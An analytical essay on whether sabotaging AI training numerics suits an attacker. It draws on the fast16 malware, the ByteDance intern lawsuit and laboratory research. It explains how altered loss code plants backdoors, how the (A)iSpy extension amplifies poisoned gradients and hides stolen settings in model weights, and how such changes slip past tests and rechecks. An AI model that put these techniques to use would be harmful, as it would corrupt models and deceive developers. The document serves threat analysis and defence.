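# Is tampering with the numerics of AI training frameworks worth an attacker's while?

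## What training numerics are and what an attacker could want from them

Training numerics are the arithmetic by which a machine-learning model learns from data. They consist of calculating the model's error, adjusting the model to reduce that error, generating the random numbers used in training, and rounding every intermediate result. Most developers take this arithmetic from a training framework, shared software such as PyTorch or JAX that runs the calculations on graphics processors (GPUs) and similar chips. Someone able to alter the framework, or the code a laboratory builds on top of it, could therefore corrupt what a model learns without touching the training data or the finished model.

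There is a precedent of sorts outside AI. SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026), a report from the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, describes malware with parts dating from 2005 that falsified the results of high-precision calculation software. It is harder to say whether the same idea would be worthwhile against an AI laboratory, mainly because an attacker could spend the same time and money on other attacks. Tampering with numerics is worth an attacker's while only if it does better than planting misleading examples in the training data, stealing the finished model, or slipping ordinary password-stealing malware into a software update.

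### One training step

A neural network is a very large set of adjustable numbers, its weights, and training changes them a little at a time. At each step the software draws a batch of examples at random from the training data. The model computes an output for each example, and a loss function compares the outputs with the correct answers to give a single number, the loss, which measures how wrong the model was. For a language model the example is a stretch of text and the correct answer is the word that actually comes next. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, write the calculation as

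ℓ = L(θ(x), y)

where θ is the model, x the input, y the correct answer and L the rule for comparing output with answer. A procedure known as backpropagation then works back through the model and computes the gradient, g = ∇ℓ, which fixes the direction and size of the change in each weight that would reduce the loss. Last comes the optimizer, the part of the program that actually changes the weights. In its simplest form it computes

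new θ = old θ − η × g

where η, the learning rate, sets how large a step to take. Then the software draws the next batch and begins again.

Backpropagation and the optimizer both depend on the loss. If the loss is incorrect, they can run exactly as their developers wrote them and still push the weights in the wrong direction.

Training uses random numbers for more than drawing batches. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) lists the other uses, which include splitting the data into training and test sets, setting the starting values of the weights, and randomly cropping and colour-shifting training images to add variety. Random numbers are also needed for dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that it does not rely too heavily on any of them, and for the noise that some developers add to gradients to protect the privacy of the people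 whose data they use. Each use can go wrong in its own way. For instance, if all the weights start out identical, they all receive the same gradient and the network does not learn. The numbers come from a pseudorandom number generator (PRNG), an algorithm that turns a starting value, the seed, into a sequence that looks random. Anyone who has the seed can compute the whole sequence.

Precision is the number of bits a computer uses to store a number, which determines how coarsely it rounds. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the result back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s to each other first, the total is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Training consists largely of sums like these, often over 16-bit numbers. *Reproducibility* (2026), a page of PyTorch's documentation, describes how the framework handles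 this problem in attention, the operation a language model uses to relate the words of a text to one another. One of PyTorch's versions of attention keeps its running totals in 32 bits by default, even when the inputs have 16. Developers can turn this off to gain speed, but doing so changes the results.

According to the same page, PyTorch does not guarantee fully reproducible results across releases or platforms. Two runs of the same training job may differ slightly even if nobody has tampered with them, so a small unexplained difference is weak evidence of tampering. Developers can force many operations to give the same result every time, but this often makes them slower.

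### The layers of software

Several layers of code share the work of a training step, and different people maintain them.

| Layer | Its part in a training step | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory's own scripts and forks (private copies of shared code that the laboratory has changed) | Choice of data, model, seeds and settings; often the loss | The laboratory, usually starting from open-source code |
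| Shared framework, such as PyTorch or JAX | Gradients, standard random-number functions, handling of number formats | Companies and outside contributors, in the open |
| Compiler, such as XLA | Translation of the framework's operations into programs for a particular chip | Framework developers and chip makers |
| Kernels, small programs that each carry out one numerical operation on the chip | Multiplication, addition and the rounding inside them | Chip makers, framework developers, researchers |

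These layers are not cleanly separated. PyTorch has its own random number generators, one for CPUs and another for GPUs. JAX gets its random numbers through XLA, which relies on a further library, and Prabhu and colleagues argue that stacked dependencies of this kind make the source of randomness hard to verify. PyTorch's attention function chooses among several sets of kernels at runtime. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that, of three popular collections of model code built on PyTorch, two kept the loss computation in separate modules and the third computed the loss inside each model.

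Code in a shared framework or kernel library may run in thousands of organisations, but the laboratory the attacker is targeting may use an old version or its own fork. The laboratory's private scripts are certain to run there, but they are much harder for an outsider to access.

### Payoffs and attackers

An attacker's most ambitious goal in corrupting numerics is a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a chosen trigger. In one of Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's examples, a model that judges whether reviews are favourable rates every review containing a certain name as positive, but works normally on other inputs. The attacker gains nothing until somebody deploys the model where the trigger will appear.

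Quiet sabotage has the more modest aim of making the model worse, or its training slower, in a way that looks like bad luck or an ordinary bug. Badly chosen starting weights can lower a model's accuracy, as Prabhu and colleagues note, and can also lengthen training. Manipulating the order of batches can do the same, and may even undo progress already made. An attacker may be satisfied with delay alone, where the model turns out as good as its developers hoped but arrives months late and after a great deal of wasted computing.

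Altered training code can also leak secrets, because it handles the data directly. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes an attack on fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on an organisation's own data. Malicious code supplied with the model picks out rare, random-looking secrets during training, and an attacker can later extract them from the model with a trigger. *Hidden Data Privacy Breaches in Federated Learning* (2024) describes a related attack on federated learning, in which many users train a shared model without handing over their data. A malicious server changes the training code so that it can reconstruct that data.

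The US standards institute, NIST (2025), classifies attacks on AI systems by whether they break availability, integrity or privacy. A backdoor violates integrity and a leak violates privacy. Delay and quiet sabotage fit less well. A model that arrives late or slightly degraded roughly fits NIST's definition of an availability breakdown, which is a loss of timely and reliable access to a system's services, but there is no outage for anyone to notice.

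The value of these outcomes depends on who is attacking. *Securing AI Model Weights*, the security company Irregular's account of a report written with the research organisation RAND, describes attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals after money to states with large resources. The criminals would most obviously want secrets, since passwords and private data have buyers. A backdoor would need a very particular buyer. Quiet sabotage is close to worthless to them because it gives them nothing to sell, and a ransom demand would reveal it.

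A rival firm has more reason to care about time. *Rational Choice of Security Measures via Multi-Parameter Attack Trees*, by Buldas, Laud and colleagues, analyzes a competitor that steals a software company's unfinished code to reach the market first. Using altered figures from a real company, it values that head start at $6 million. Slowing the victim down would give the rival some of the same lead. But a rival inside a laboratory's systems could also copy its research methods, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* warns that a leak of these could erode a technological lead. Copying would advance the rival's own work, while sabotage would only slow one of its competitors.

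Insiders have different motives. Some have a grievance and may want only to cause damage or delay, while others work for an outside party and pursue its goals. Insiders already have the access that outsiders must gain, but they could lose their jobs and perhaps go to prison if a colleague traces the change to them.

States could value all four payoffs. A backdoor in a model that a foreign government relies on might be useful for years, and slowing another country's AI programme could be an end in itself. States also have means that other attackers lack. The US National Academies' *Technical and Operational Considerations in Cyberattack and Cyberexploitation* notes that a state may use appeals to patriotism, bribery or blackmail to persuade a software vendor or an employee to insert a secret weakness into a product.

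### Access and payload

These groups need not do all the work themselves. The Atlantic Council's *A Primer on the Proliferation of Offensive Cyber Capabilities* (2021) lists "Access-as-a-Service" providers alongside governments and criminal groups, and treats finding and exploiting weaknesses as a separate capability from making a payload. Access is how an attacker gets code into the victim's system, and the payload is what that code does there. In the National Academies' filing cabinet analogy, the vulnerability is a lock that is easy to pick, access is a path to the cabinet, and the payload is whatever the intruder does once the drawer is open, such as destroying or altering the papers. Spying and sabotage need the same vulnerability and access, and technically differ only in the payload.

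Much of the confusion about attacks on training software comes from mixing up access and payload. A compromised release pipeline (the accounts, build machines and package registries through which software reaches its users) is a form of access, while a change to the numerics is a payload that has to arrive by some route. It makes little sense to compare them as rival attacks, because a compromised pipeline achieves nothing until it delivers something. An attacker who has access still has to choose what to deliver. The same malicious update could carry a numerical change that may or may not spoil a model several months later, or a program that copies passwords and keys within minutes. Access to a laboratory's systems might also let the attacker reach the model weights.

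Data poisoning is a different kind of alternative because it needs no access to code. The attacker places chosen examples where the developers will collect them. NIST accordingly treats control of the training data and control of the source code as separate capabilities. Its examples of source code that an attacker might modify are the random number generator and third-party libraries. Code poisoning still has an advantage when the attacker cannot reach the data. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that data poisoning is not feasible when a company generates its own data or when outsiders cannot easily modify the data.

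The National Academies note that some cyber weapons work only once or a few times, so an attacker who uses a conspicuous payload can lose the access used to deliver it. A numerical change that passes for a bug might let the attacker keep that access, which is one point in favour of numerical payloads. However, careful espionage is also quiet, and it yields something of value from the first day.

### The yardstick

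A rough formula puts these considerations together:

**expected gain = P(access) × P(reach) × P(survives review and tests) × P(intended effect) × value − effort − P(discovery) × cost of discovery**

P stands for probability, and each of the first four assumes that the earlier ones have gone the attacker's way.

- P(access) is the chance of getting the change into the software at all.
- P(reach) is the chance that the altered software ends up in the training run the attacker cares about.
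- P(survives review and tests) is the chance that nobody catches and removes the change before it has done its work. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov reported in 2020 that the tests in the three collections they examined checked only the shape of the loss, meaning the dimensions of the result, and never its value.
- P(intended effect) is the chance that the change does what the attacker wanted. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call code poisoning a blind attack, because its author sees neither the training run nor the resulting model, and cannot adjust the code once it is in place.
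- Value is what success is worth to this particular attacker.
- Effort is the cost of preparing the attack, including the expertise and any bribes, and the attacker pays it whether or not the attack works.
- P(discovery) is the chance that somebody finds the change before it has paid off, or traces it to its author.
- The cost of discovery is what the attacker then loses beyond the missed gain, such as their liberty, or access they had hoped to use again.

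Because the first four terms multiply, middling odds at each stage give poor odds overall. If the chance of success at each stage is one in two, the chance of passing all four is one in sixteen. A password thief must pass the same first stage, but can profit from almost any machine the update reaches and does not have to wait for a model to finish training.

The formula closely resembles an earlier one by Buldas and colleagues, who weigh an attacker's gains and chance of success against preparation costs and expected penalties, and regard an attack as unlikely if the result is negative. In one of their examples, an attacker spends $14,000 for a 10% chance of gaining $150,000. Allowing for the risk of punishment, the expected result is a loss of $100. If the chance of success were 10.1%, with everything else the same, the attack would be profitable. Nobody can estimate the odds of sabotaging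 a training run to a tenth of a percentage point. Buldas and colleagues also warn that probabilities are very hard to judge for targeted attacks, which may happen only once in a given setting, and that companies are reluctant to share information about past incidents.

No public source measures all the terms of the formula for an attack on training software, but the known cases can bound them. An accidental bug that went unnoticed for years gives some idea of how long a wrong calculation can survive review, though its author was not trying to steer the result. Laboratory attacks indicate what a numerical change can achieve when the attacker is given access and reach. Real compromises of release pipelines give a sense of how often attackers gain both and what they then choose to deliver.

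## Two recorded cases: the fast16 malware and the ByteDance intern

Deliberate sabotage of a calculation rarely comes to light, but it did in these two cases. The fast16 malware, from 2005, falsified engineering simulations. It had nothing to do with AI, but researchers have analyzed its code almost instruction by instruction. In 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern for interfering with the training of AI models, but the public knows very little about what the intern changed.

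### How fast16 altered a calculation

fast16 consists of a carrier program, which copies itself from one Windows computer to another, and a driver, which does the sabotage. A driver runs inside the operating system, and this one sat between the disk and everything else. Whenever Windows read a program from the disk, the driver could alter the code on its way into memory. The driver's compilation date is July 2005 and the carrier's is August 2005.

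According to SentinelLABS, the driver looked for the right program by checking only .EXE files with a marker left by Intel's compiler and comparing their code with 101 rules. Each rule contained a short pattern of bytes, and some patterns had gaps so that they could match slightly different versions of the same code. Some rules took effect only after others had matched, which let the driver make a change in several steps. Most of the rules diverted the program mid-run to code that the attackers had added.

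Diversions of this kind are common in malware, but a longer block of floating-point instructions, which processors use for numbers with fractional parts, stood out. It scaled the values in three arrays (lists of numbers) taken from the running program. SentinelLABS could tell that the block was meant to change numerical results, but not what the numbers represented.

To find the programs the attackers were targeting, the researchers turned the rules into search signatures and ran them over a large collection of software from the period. Fewer than ten files matched two or more patterns. The strongest matches pointed to three packages: LS-DYNA 970, which simulates events such as crashes and explosions; PKPM, a Chinese program for designing buildings; and MOHID, a Portuguese system for modelling water.

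Later work removed two programs from this list and added one. *Fast16: Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Tool Was Built to Subvert Nuclear Weapons Simulations* (2026), from Broadcom's Symantec, confirmed LS-DYNA as a target and identified a similar package, AUTODYN, as another. Red Sky Alliance's *Beyond Vulnerability Discovery*, which republishes follow-up research by SentinelLABS from July 2026, rules out PKPM and MOHID. Some of the malware's rules match code in those two programs, but only in haphazard fragments, often in generic compiler-generated code, whereas the matches in LS-DYNA form a meaningful sequence of changes. The accidental matches were a risk for the attackers, because even malware this selective could have altered a program they weren't targeting.

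Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026), an independent analysis published days after the first report, describes what the added function did with the numbers. The function did nothing until the simulation had passed five times an initial value. It also tracked the highest value that another quantity had reached. Once the conditions on both were met, it calculated a distortion and used it for the rest of the simulation. It left values below a lower threshold unaltered, replaced values above an upper threshold with a fixed level, and joined the two with a straight line. It worked in both single and double precision, with separate settings for each.

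Reversemode could not identify the quantities, but Symantec could. In one of the routines for LS-DYNA, the trigger was the density of the simulated material and the altered result was its stress, which in this setting amounts to its internal pressure. The routine left the stress alone until the density reached 30 grams per cubic centimetre, and then reduced it steadily, to 1% of the true value at a density of 60. In the range between those densities this comes to

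altered stress = true stress × [1 − 0.99 × (ρ − 30) / 30]

where ρ is the density. At a density of 31.5 the stress is about 5% too low, and at 33 about 10%. The error therefore starts at nothing and grows, with no sudden jump for an engineer to notice on a graph. The routine altered three stress values, one for each direction in space, and these may well be the contents of the three arrays.

Symantec found two other routines. One cut its output to a tenth of the normal value when an input lay between 30 and 65. The other used a sloping reduction whose steepness depended on the AUTODYN version it targeted.

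The LS-DYNA routine also checked which mathematical model the user had chosen, and went ahead only if it was one of three that describe high explosives. A car-crash simulation on the same infected computer would have come out right, as would most of the standard problems an engineer might run to test the software.

### Why it had to spread

An engineer who distrusts a result can run the simulation again on another computer. SentinelLABS points out that a check on a separate system would have foiled fast16, and that the malware's ability to spread made this less likely. The carrier looked for other Windows machines on the same network, copied itself to them through shared folders with weak or default administrator passwords, and installed the driver there too. It then slept for a while and started again. If the engineer reran the simulation at the next desk, the result would probably match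 the first, because the same malware was falsifying both.

The attackers also limited fast16's spread. It checked for 18 security products and did not install itself where it found one. Symantec adds that it copied itself only to addresses on the local network. If it had spread further, it would have reached many more people who might examine it, none of whom would have been running the simulations it targeted.

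A second calculation is a useful check only to the extent that it does not share the first one's faults. Another computer on the same network was not independent enough. Another release of LS-DYNA might not have been either, because fast16's rules fall into nine or ten groups, each for a different build of the simulation software. Even switching to AUTODYN could have failed. A smaller test problem would have given the right answer on an infected machine, because it would not have triggered the distortion. To expose the sabotage, the engineers needed to repeat the same calculation on a machine with no connection to the first, using software from a separate source that the attackers had not anticipated. They would not have needed to suspect malware, because a disagreement between the two results would have been reason enough to investigate.

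The engineers may have tried something like this. Symantec noticed that a group of rules for an older version of the software seemed to come after a group for a newer version. Its researchers suggest that users may have seen strange results and gone back to the older version, and that the attackers then added rules for it. This assumes that the attackers added the groups in order, and Symantec calls the evidence anecdotal. If the researchers are right, switching versions was a sensible response that failed because the attackers were still watching.

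### Author, victim and effect

Anyone with a copy of fast16 can check what its code does, but it is much harder to establish who wrote it, whose simulations it reached and whether it harmed them.

The main clue to fast16's author is a 2017 leak, in which a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The leak included a list of drivers that NSA operators might come across on a computer they had broken into, with a note beside fast16 that there was nothing to see and they should carry on. This indicates that the NSA knew of fast16 and wanted its operators to leave it alone, which would make sense if the malware was its own or an ally's. SentinelLABS also found traces of an old Unix system for tracking source code, which is unusual in Windows software of the time and suggests engineers with a background in government or military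 work. Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026) calls the malware almost certainly state-sponsored and probably American. That is reasonable, but nobody has produced direct evidence of who wrote it.

The victim's identity is also an inference, though the physics narrows the field. Symantec argues that the density threshold fits uranium, which can reach it only under the shock compression of an implosion weapon. Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* quotes David Albright, a physicist who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, as saying that the timing, the access required and the focus on uranium point to Iran. He could not exclude North Korea or possibly Syria. Academic publications show that Iranians were using both LS-DYNA and AUTODYN at the time. Iran also fits the history of Stuxnet, the malware that the United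 States and Israel used against Iran's uranium centrifuges. SentinelLABS places fast16 at least five years before Stuxnet, but Zero Day treats the two as roughly contemporary, since Stuxnet's developers registered domains for it in November 2005 and its operators deployed it in 2007.

The accounts differ somewhat on what the engineers would have seen. Zero Day describes false pressure readings that would have made a successful design look like a failure. In Symantec's test, the alteration made the simulated material compress more than it should have. These accounts may be compatible, because a material that pushes back too weakly is easier to squeeze. A pressure that is too low at one point in the simulation could therefore produce a density that is too high later. Symantec leaves open whether users saw false success, false failure or just inconsistent results, and notes that an expert might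 have spotted results that did not fit together.

Albright thinks the most likely outcome was wasted time and low morale, and doubts that faulty calculations ever reached real equipment. Before Symantec identified the material, Reversemode had guessed that parts might fail earlier than their designers expected. Both were reasoning from the code. The engineers have given no public account, and it is not clear that they ever found fast16 on their machines. Delay is plausible, but nobody has publicly demonstrated any damage.

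### The ByteDance intern

ByteDance has confirmed only a few details. Tech.co's *TikTok Parent ByteDance Fired an Intern for Sabotaging AI Training* quotes an October 2024 company statement that an intern had "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project belonging to its commercial technology team. The company had dismissed the intern in August and informed his university and industry associations.

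In its lawsuit, ByteDance claims that the intern tampered with the project's code in June and July 2024 because he was dissatisfied with the allocation of resources, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). The company wants 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan for expenses and a public apology. It maintains that the interference did not affect its official projects or other business. Chen's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project*, which describes the company's internal disciplinary notice, reports that the intern repeatedly denied wrongdoing.

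The Haidian District People's Court in Beijing accepted the case in November 2024 (Wang and Jin, *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*). There seems to be no public report of a judgment or settlement since, so the tampering, the motive and the size of the loss remain ByteDance's allegations.

Far larger figures circulated on social media. One rumour was that the intern had disrupted a training run on 8,000 GPUs and caused millions of dollars in losses. Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'*, relays another, that he attended meetings about the problem while pretending to know nothing. That article's headline states $10 million in damage as fact. ByteDance called the rumours about the GPUs and the money "seriously exaggerated", according to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal (2024).

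A company has reasons to play down an embarrassing breach in public, but in court it has to put a figure on its loss and would normally want compensation for all of it. ByteDance's request for $1.1 million is therefore some evidence against the figure of $10 million, though weak evidence, because a company might also limit its claim to what it can prove or what a former intern could conceivably pay.

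The alleged tampering lasted at most two months, and ByteDance dismissed the intern no more than three months after it began. Those dates do not show how long any single training job ran with altered code, or whether the team spent most of that time looking for a bug. Press reports do not explain how ByteDance traced the changes to the intern. Software teams usually record who changed which file, so those records may have identified him, but a colleague's suspicion or a mistake of his own would fit the dates equally well.

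This may not have been numerical sabotage. Tampering with training code could mean corrupting gradients or random numbers, but it could also mean crashing jobs or deleting their results. The case is good evidence that someone with ordinary access can disrupt model training for weeks, but poor evidence of how well an attack on the arithmetic would work.

### What the attackers spent and gained

The two cases lie near opposite ends of the range of possible attackers. If the allegations are true, the intern's job gave him access to the code, and because he worked on the project, he could be fairly sure that his changes would reach the training runs he wanted to disrupt. He also had the necessary skill. Yicai's *Ex-Intern Sued by ByteDance Wins Global AI Paper Award* reports that he was the first of five authors on a paper that won an award at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. ByteDance's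 commercial products and technology department had published the paper with Peking University.

fast16's authors had to get into a closed network. The published analyses do not explain how the first copy arrived. They also needed to know which simulation programs the engineers used, in which versions, and which explosives models they selected. Vikram Thakur of Symantec told Zero Day that the expertise and human effort involved were "massive". Very little of this shows in the size of the code. The function that Reversemode studied takes up 1,104 bytes, with another 170 for its settings, which is less than a page of plain text. The expensive part was knowing what to put in it.

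Thakur also thinks the attackers may have received continuing intelligence about which software the engineers used, because the rules for different versions do not follow their release order. If so, fast16 would have required continuing resources as well as a large initial investment.

Such an outlay makes sense only for an attacker who values delay very highly, as a state might if a rival were trying to build a nuclear weapon (or, conceivably, a powerful AI model). fast16 stole nothing its developers could sell. The intern's alleged gain was smaller and more personal. If he acted out of anger over resources, disrupting the project may have been satisfying in itself, but there is no suggestion that he made money from it.

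The consequences of discovery also differed. The intern lost his position within about three months and then faced a claim for 8 million yuan. The people behind fast16 have suffered no known penalty. The malware's name became public in 2017, and in October of that year someone uploaded a sample to VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files with many antivirus programs, but it attracted almost no attention. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelLABS found the sample in 2019, and he and Vitaly Kamluk published their explanation in April 2026, nearly 21 years after the driver's compilation date. By then, the attackers would already have benefited from any delay the malware caused.

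A modern attacker should not count on going undetected for so long. Kamluk's analysis took about three weeks of dedicated expert work. With AI assistance, a less experienced analyst could do the same job in eight to ten hours, according to research republished by Red Sky Alliance. In July 2026, three runs of a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, worked through all eight stages of a test based on the investigation, although they made serious mistakes and needed human supervision. AI therefore makes a suspicious file easier to understand, but someone still has to find the file and decide to examine it. Fast16 was on VirusTotal for two years before anyone did.

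Neither case shows how often such tampering is discovered. If a team mistook the effects of a numerical change for an unlucky training run, there would be no lawsuit or malware sample, so the known cases must be ones in which something revealed the attack.

### From engineering software to a training run

fast16 needed a worm because its targets worked on separate computers. In a large training run the laboratory does the spreading itself, by installing the same framework and the same scripts on every machine. A saboteur who has altered that software reaches all of them at once. It follows that repeating a suspicious step on the next machine in the rack is almost worthless as a check, for the same reason that moving to the next desk would have been. The second computation has to use code from a separate source, such as an independently written version of the same operation.

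Recomputing a single training step is feasible in principle. With the same weights, batch and random numbers, the loss and gradient should match, apart from rounding. The comparison therefore needs a tolerance, and any change smaller than the tolerance will pass. If engineers had checked fast16's LS-DYNA routine with a tolerance of 1%, then by the formula above they would have caught the distortion only at densities above about 30.3. Checking a random step also will not help if the altered code is inactive at that step, just as a car-crash simulation would not have exposed fast16.

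Much of what made fast16 precise has no counterpart in AI training. Its developers knew which quantity the engineers were watching, at what density it became important, and which way to push it. No one can identify a particular gradient that decides whether a model succeeds or fails. An attacker who only wants a worse model does not need one, but cannot predict how much worse the model will be or whether anyone will care. The laboratory may end up with a slightly weaker model than planned and release it anyway.

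The victims also had unusually little to compare their results with. Albright believes that by 2005 Iran was continuing its weapons research with computer simulations alone, without physical tests. If so, the simulations were the engineers' only evidence about their design. AI developers, by contrast, can watch the loss throughout training and stop at any point to test the unfinished model on tasks with known answers, so a serious drop in quality will show up sooner or later.

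Victims who notice the damage may still not suspect sabotage. Thakur notes that in 2005 people still mostly trusted their computers, and that the engineers would probably have blamed their design or the simulation program before they thought of an attack. AI developers today know about malware, but they also know that training runs go wrong for many innocent reasons, so a bug is still the natural first guess. Sabotage can therefore waste more of the victim's time in a search for a bug that does not exist, which helps an attacker who wants delay.

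Restarts mostly favour the defender. Developers regularly save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, to return to after a failure. Once they have removed the altered code, they can resume from a checkpoint that predates the damage and lose only the work done since. If they restart without finding the cause, the error will return. However, developers often change the machines, settings or software version when they restart, and each change may disable the sabotage or produce a visible difference between the results before and after it.

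fast16's authors faced a slower version of the same problem. They had to write new rules for each build because they were altering finished programs whose bytes changed from one release to the next. Someone who tampers with a framework's source code escapes that chore, since the change carries over into later releases until a developer rewrites the function or reads it closely enough to notice. The change may still miss a laboratory that runs its own fork or has replaced the function with a faster one. An insider can see this and adapt, but an outsider would need either luck or the sort of continuing intelligence that fast16's authors may have had.

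## Experiments that change the loss and gradients

fast16's authors knew in advance which numbers to falsify and by how much. Researchers who attack AI training in the laboratory have looked for ways to manage without that knowledge, usually by writing code that adjusts itself while training runs. This line of work starts with Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, who released their study of blind attacks in 2020 and presented it at the USENIX Security conference in August 2021.

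### One loss for two tasks

The attacker changes only the code that computes the loss. They know only what the model is for, which kinds of model the victim might use and roughly what the data looks like.

At each step, the altered code computes the ordinary loss. It then makes copies of the batch's inputs, adds the trigger to them, gives them the labels the attacker wants and computes a second loss. The rest of the program receives a weighted sum of the two:

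ℓ = a × ℓ(main) + b × ℓ(backdoor)

By reducing this number, the optimizer trains the model for both tasks.

Choosing a and b is difficult because the main task and the backdoor task conflict. In one of the experiments, a photograph of a dog with the trigger in the corner should be classified as a dog for the main task and as a hen for the backdoor task. If b is too small, the model never learns the backdoor, and if it is too large, the model gets worse at the main task. The right values depend on the data and the model. An attacker who controlled the training could try several values, but a blind attacker gets only one attempt.

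Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov therefore made the code calculate the values. It computes a separate gradient for each task, g₁ for the main task and g₂ for the backdoor, and finds the non-negative weights a and b that sum to 1 and make the combined gradient a × g₁ + b × g₂ as short as possible. Suppose the two gradients are at right angles, and g₁ has length 3 and g₂ has length 1. With equal weights, a small step would reduce the main loss nine times as fast as the backdoor loss. The shortest combination has a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, which makes both losses fall at the same rate.

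Automatic balancing had a modest benefit in practice. The researchers tested it on a model that reads two-digit numbers, with one trigger that makes the model add the digits and another that makes it multiply them. Accuracy on the normal task was 96.0% with automatic balancing and 94.5% with three equal, fixed weights. The paper's text reports a gain of at least 3%, but its results show about 1.6 points. Both backdoors worked more than 93% of the time even with the fixed weights, which anyone could have chosen without seeing the training run. Automatic balancing may matter more when the tasks are harder to reconcile.

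The main results were as follows.

| Ordinary task | Trigger and effect | Ordinary accuracy, clean → attacked | Backdoor accuracy, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing objects, trained from scratch | Nine-pixel pattern; model answers "hen" | 65.3% → 65.3% | 0% → 99% |
| Recognizing objects, fine-tuned | Single pixel; model answers "hen" | 69.1% → 68.9% | 0% → 99% |
| Reading two-digit numbers | Pixel pattern; model adds or multiplies the digits | 95.8% → 96.0% | 1% → 95% |
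| Counting faces | Single pixel; model identifies any of four people | 87.3% → 86.9% | 4% → 62% |
| Judging film reviews | A director's name; model answers "positive" | 91.4% → 91.3% | 53% → 98% |

The object-recognition models used ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The film-review backdoor appears to have a smaller effect than the others because the clean model already gave the attacker's answer about half the time. It may still be the most useful to an attacker, since anyone who writes a review mentioning the director sets it off, whereas the pixel triggers work only if the attacker can alter the images given to the finished model.

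The attack slows training. A normal step runs the model forward once and backward once, and an attacked step adds one forward pass and two backward passes. The paper plots the delay but doesn't give a number. As a rule of thumb, a backward pass takes about twice as long as a forward one, so an attacked step would take roughly 2.7 times as long as a normal one. By the same estimate, attacking only a tenth of the batches would add less than a fifth to the total time. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov argue that users seldom know how long a job should take, because hardware and batch size affect it so much. A laboratory that runs similar jobs every week is better placed to notice the delay.

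The tests in the three code collections would not have caught any of this. They checked only the shape of the loss, which is a single number whether or not it includes a second task. Testing its value is harder because results on GPUs vary slightly from run to run. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov concluded that manual code review was the only defence against malicious contributions, and accepted that a careful reader could find their change. Their finding about these tests is not evidence about PyTorch's own tests.

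### An extension that reads gradients

In *(A)iSpy*, Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) instead put the malicious code in an extension they wrote for ONNX Runtime, Microsoft's software for running and training models. Developers install such extensions to speed up a model by rearranging its operations for a particular chip. This one also reads the gradients after backpropagation and can change them before the optimizer uses them.

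Its backdoor attack begins with ordinary data poisoning, in which a partner outside the runtime adds an image with a trigger and a false label to the training data. One such image normally has little effect. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, the resulting backdoor worked 0.3% of the time with a visible trigger and 3.2% with a nearly invisible one. In the full attack, the image also carries a faint, noise-like mark. The extension detects and removes this mark, then feeds the image back into many later batches and enlarges the resulting gradients.

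The paper's headline claim is a success rate of over 97% from a single marked image on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The detailed results support that figure only for CIFAR-10, where the two triggers worked 97% and 98% of the time. They worked about 95% to 96% of the time on CIFAR-100 and 92% to 93% on ImageNet. These rates are still very high for one image, and ordinary accuracy fell by less than 2%.

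Rahaman and colleagues attribute the effect to a thousandfold increase in the image's influence, from 0.02% of the training data to the equivalent of 20%. But CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so one image is 0.002% of them, and a thousandfold increase would bring it to only 2%. This discrepancy doesn't affect the measured success rates, but it makes the paper's account of how much amplification the attack needs look unreliable.

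Because it needs a partner, the attack takes considerably more effort than it first appears. The partner and the extension must share a secret beforehand, the marked image must get into the victim's training data, and someone must later show the trigger to the finished model. The attack also gives up one of the main advantages of code poisoning, that it can work where outsiders cannot touch the data. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's code keeps that advantage because it generates its own poisoned examples. In return, (A)iSpy's extension need not contain the trigger, so the partner can choose one later. Whether that is worth the trouble depends partly on how many poisoned documents would suffice without any code access.

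An extension's access to gradients also depends on the software. ONNX Runtime makes gradients available to extensions during training in a way that PyTorch does not. In PyTorch, code can reach them only through hooks, which are functions that a program running in the same process attaches to particular parts of the calculation. TensorRT, Nvidia's software for running finished models, gives an extension only the inputs to its own operation. These limits apply to add-ons, and someone who could alter PyTorch's source code would not need an extension interface.

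Rahaman and colleagues developed the attack in Python scripts and then moved it to ONNX Runtime. The two versions gave identical results to a tenth of a percentage point, which indicates that they carried the attack over correctly. The second version is not an independent repetition, because both started from the same saved models and used the same random seeds and poisoned images.

The other main attack in the paper steals training settings, such as the learning rate and batch size, which developers may spend weeks of computing time choosing. The extension either hides the settings in small changes to the finished weights or trains the model to answer certain harmless-looking questions with code words. The partner recovered the settings without error in every configuration, on language models with up to 7 billion weights. The message hidden in the weights is only 14 bits long, because the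 extension and the partner use the same short list of possible values for each setting, fixed in advance. The paper estimates the value of the theft by comparing the best settings with ones drawn at random from the list. A competent rival would not choose at random, so the true gain would be smaller.

This attack illustrates the best case for a numerical payload. The extension uses the model itself to carry the message out and opens no network connections, which a laboratory that monitors outgoing traffic might notice. If the laboratory does not monitor its traffic closely, ordinary malware could immediately copy the same settings and much else.

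### Making a model slightly worse

The appendix to (A)iSpy describes sabotage that needs neither a partner nor poisoned data. The extension waits until training is well advanced, then adds random noise to the gradients so that the model stops improving slightly short of the performance it should have reached.

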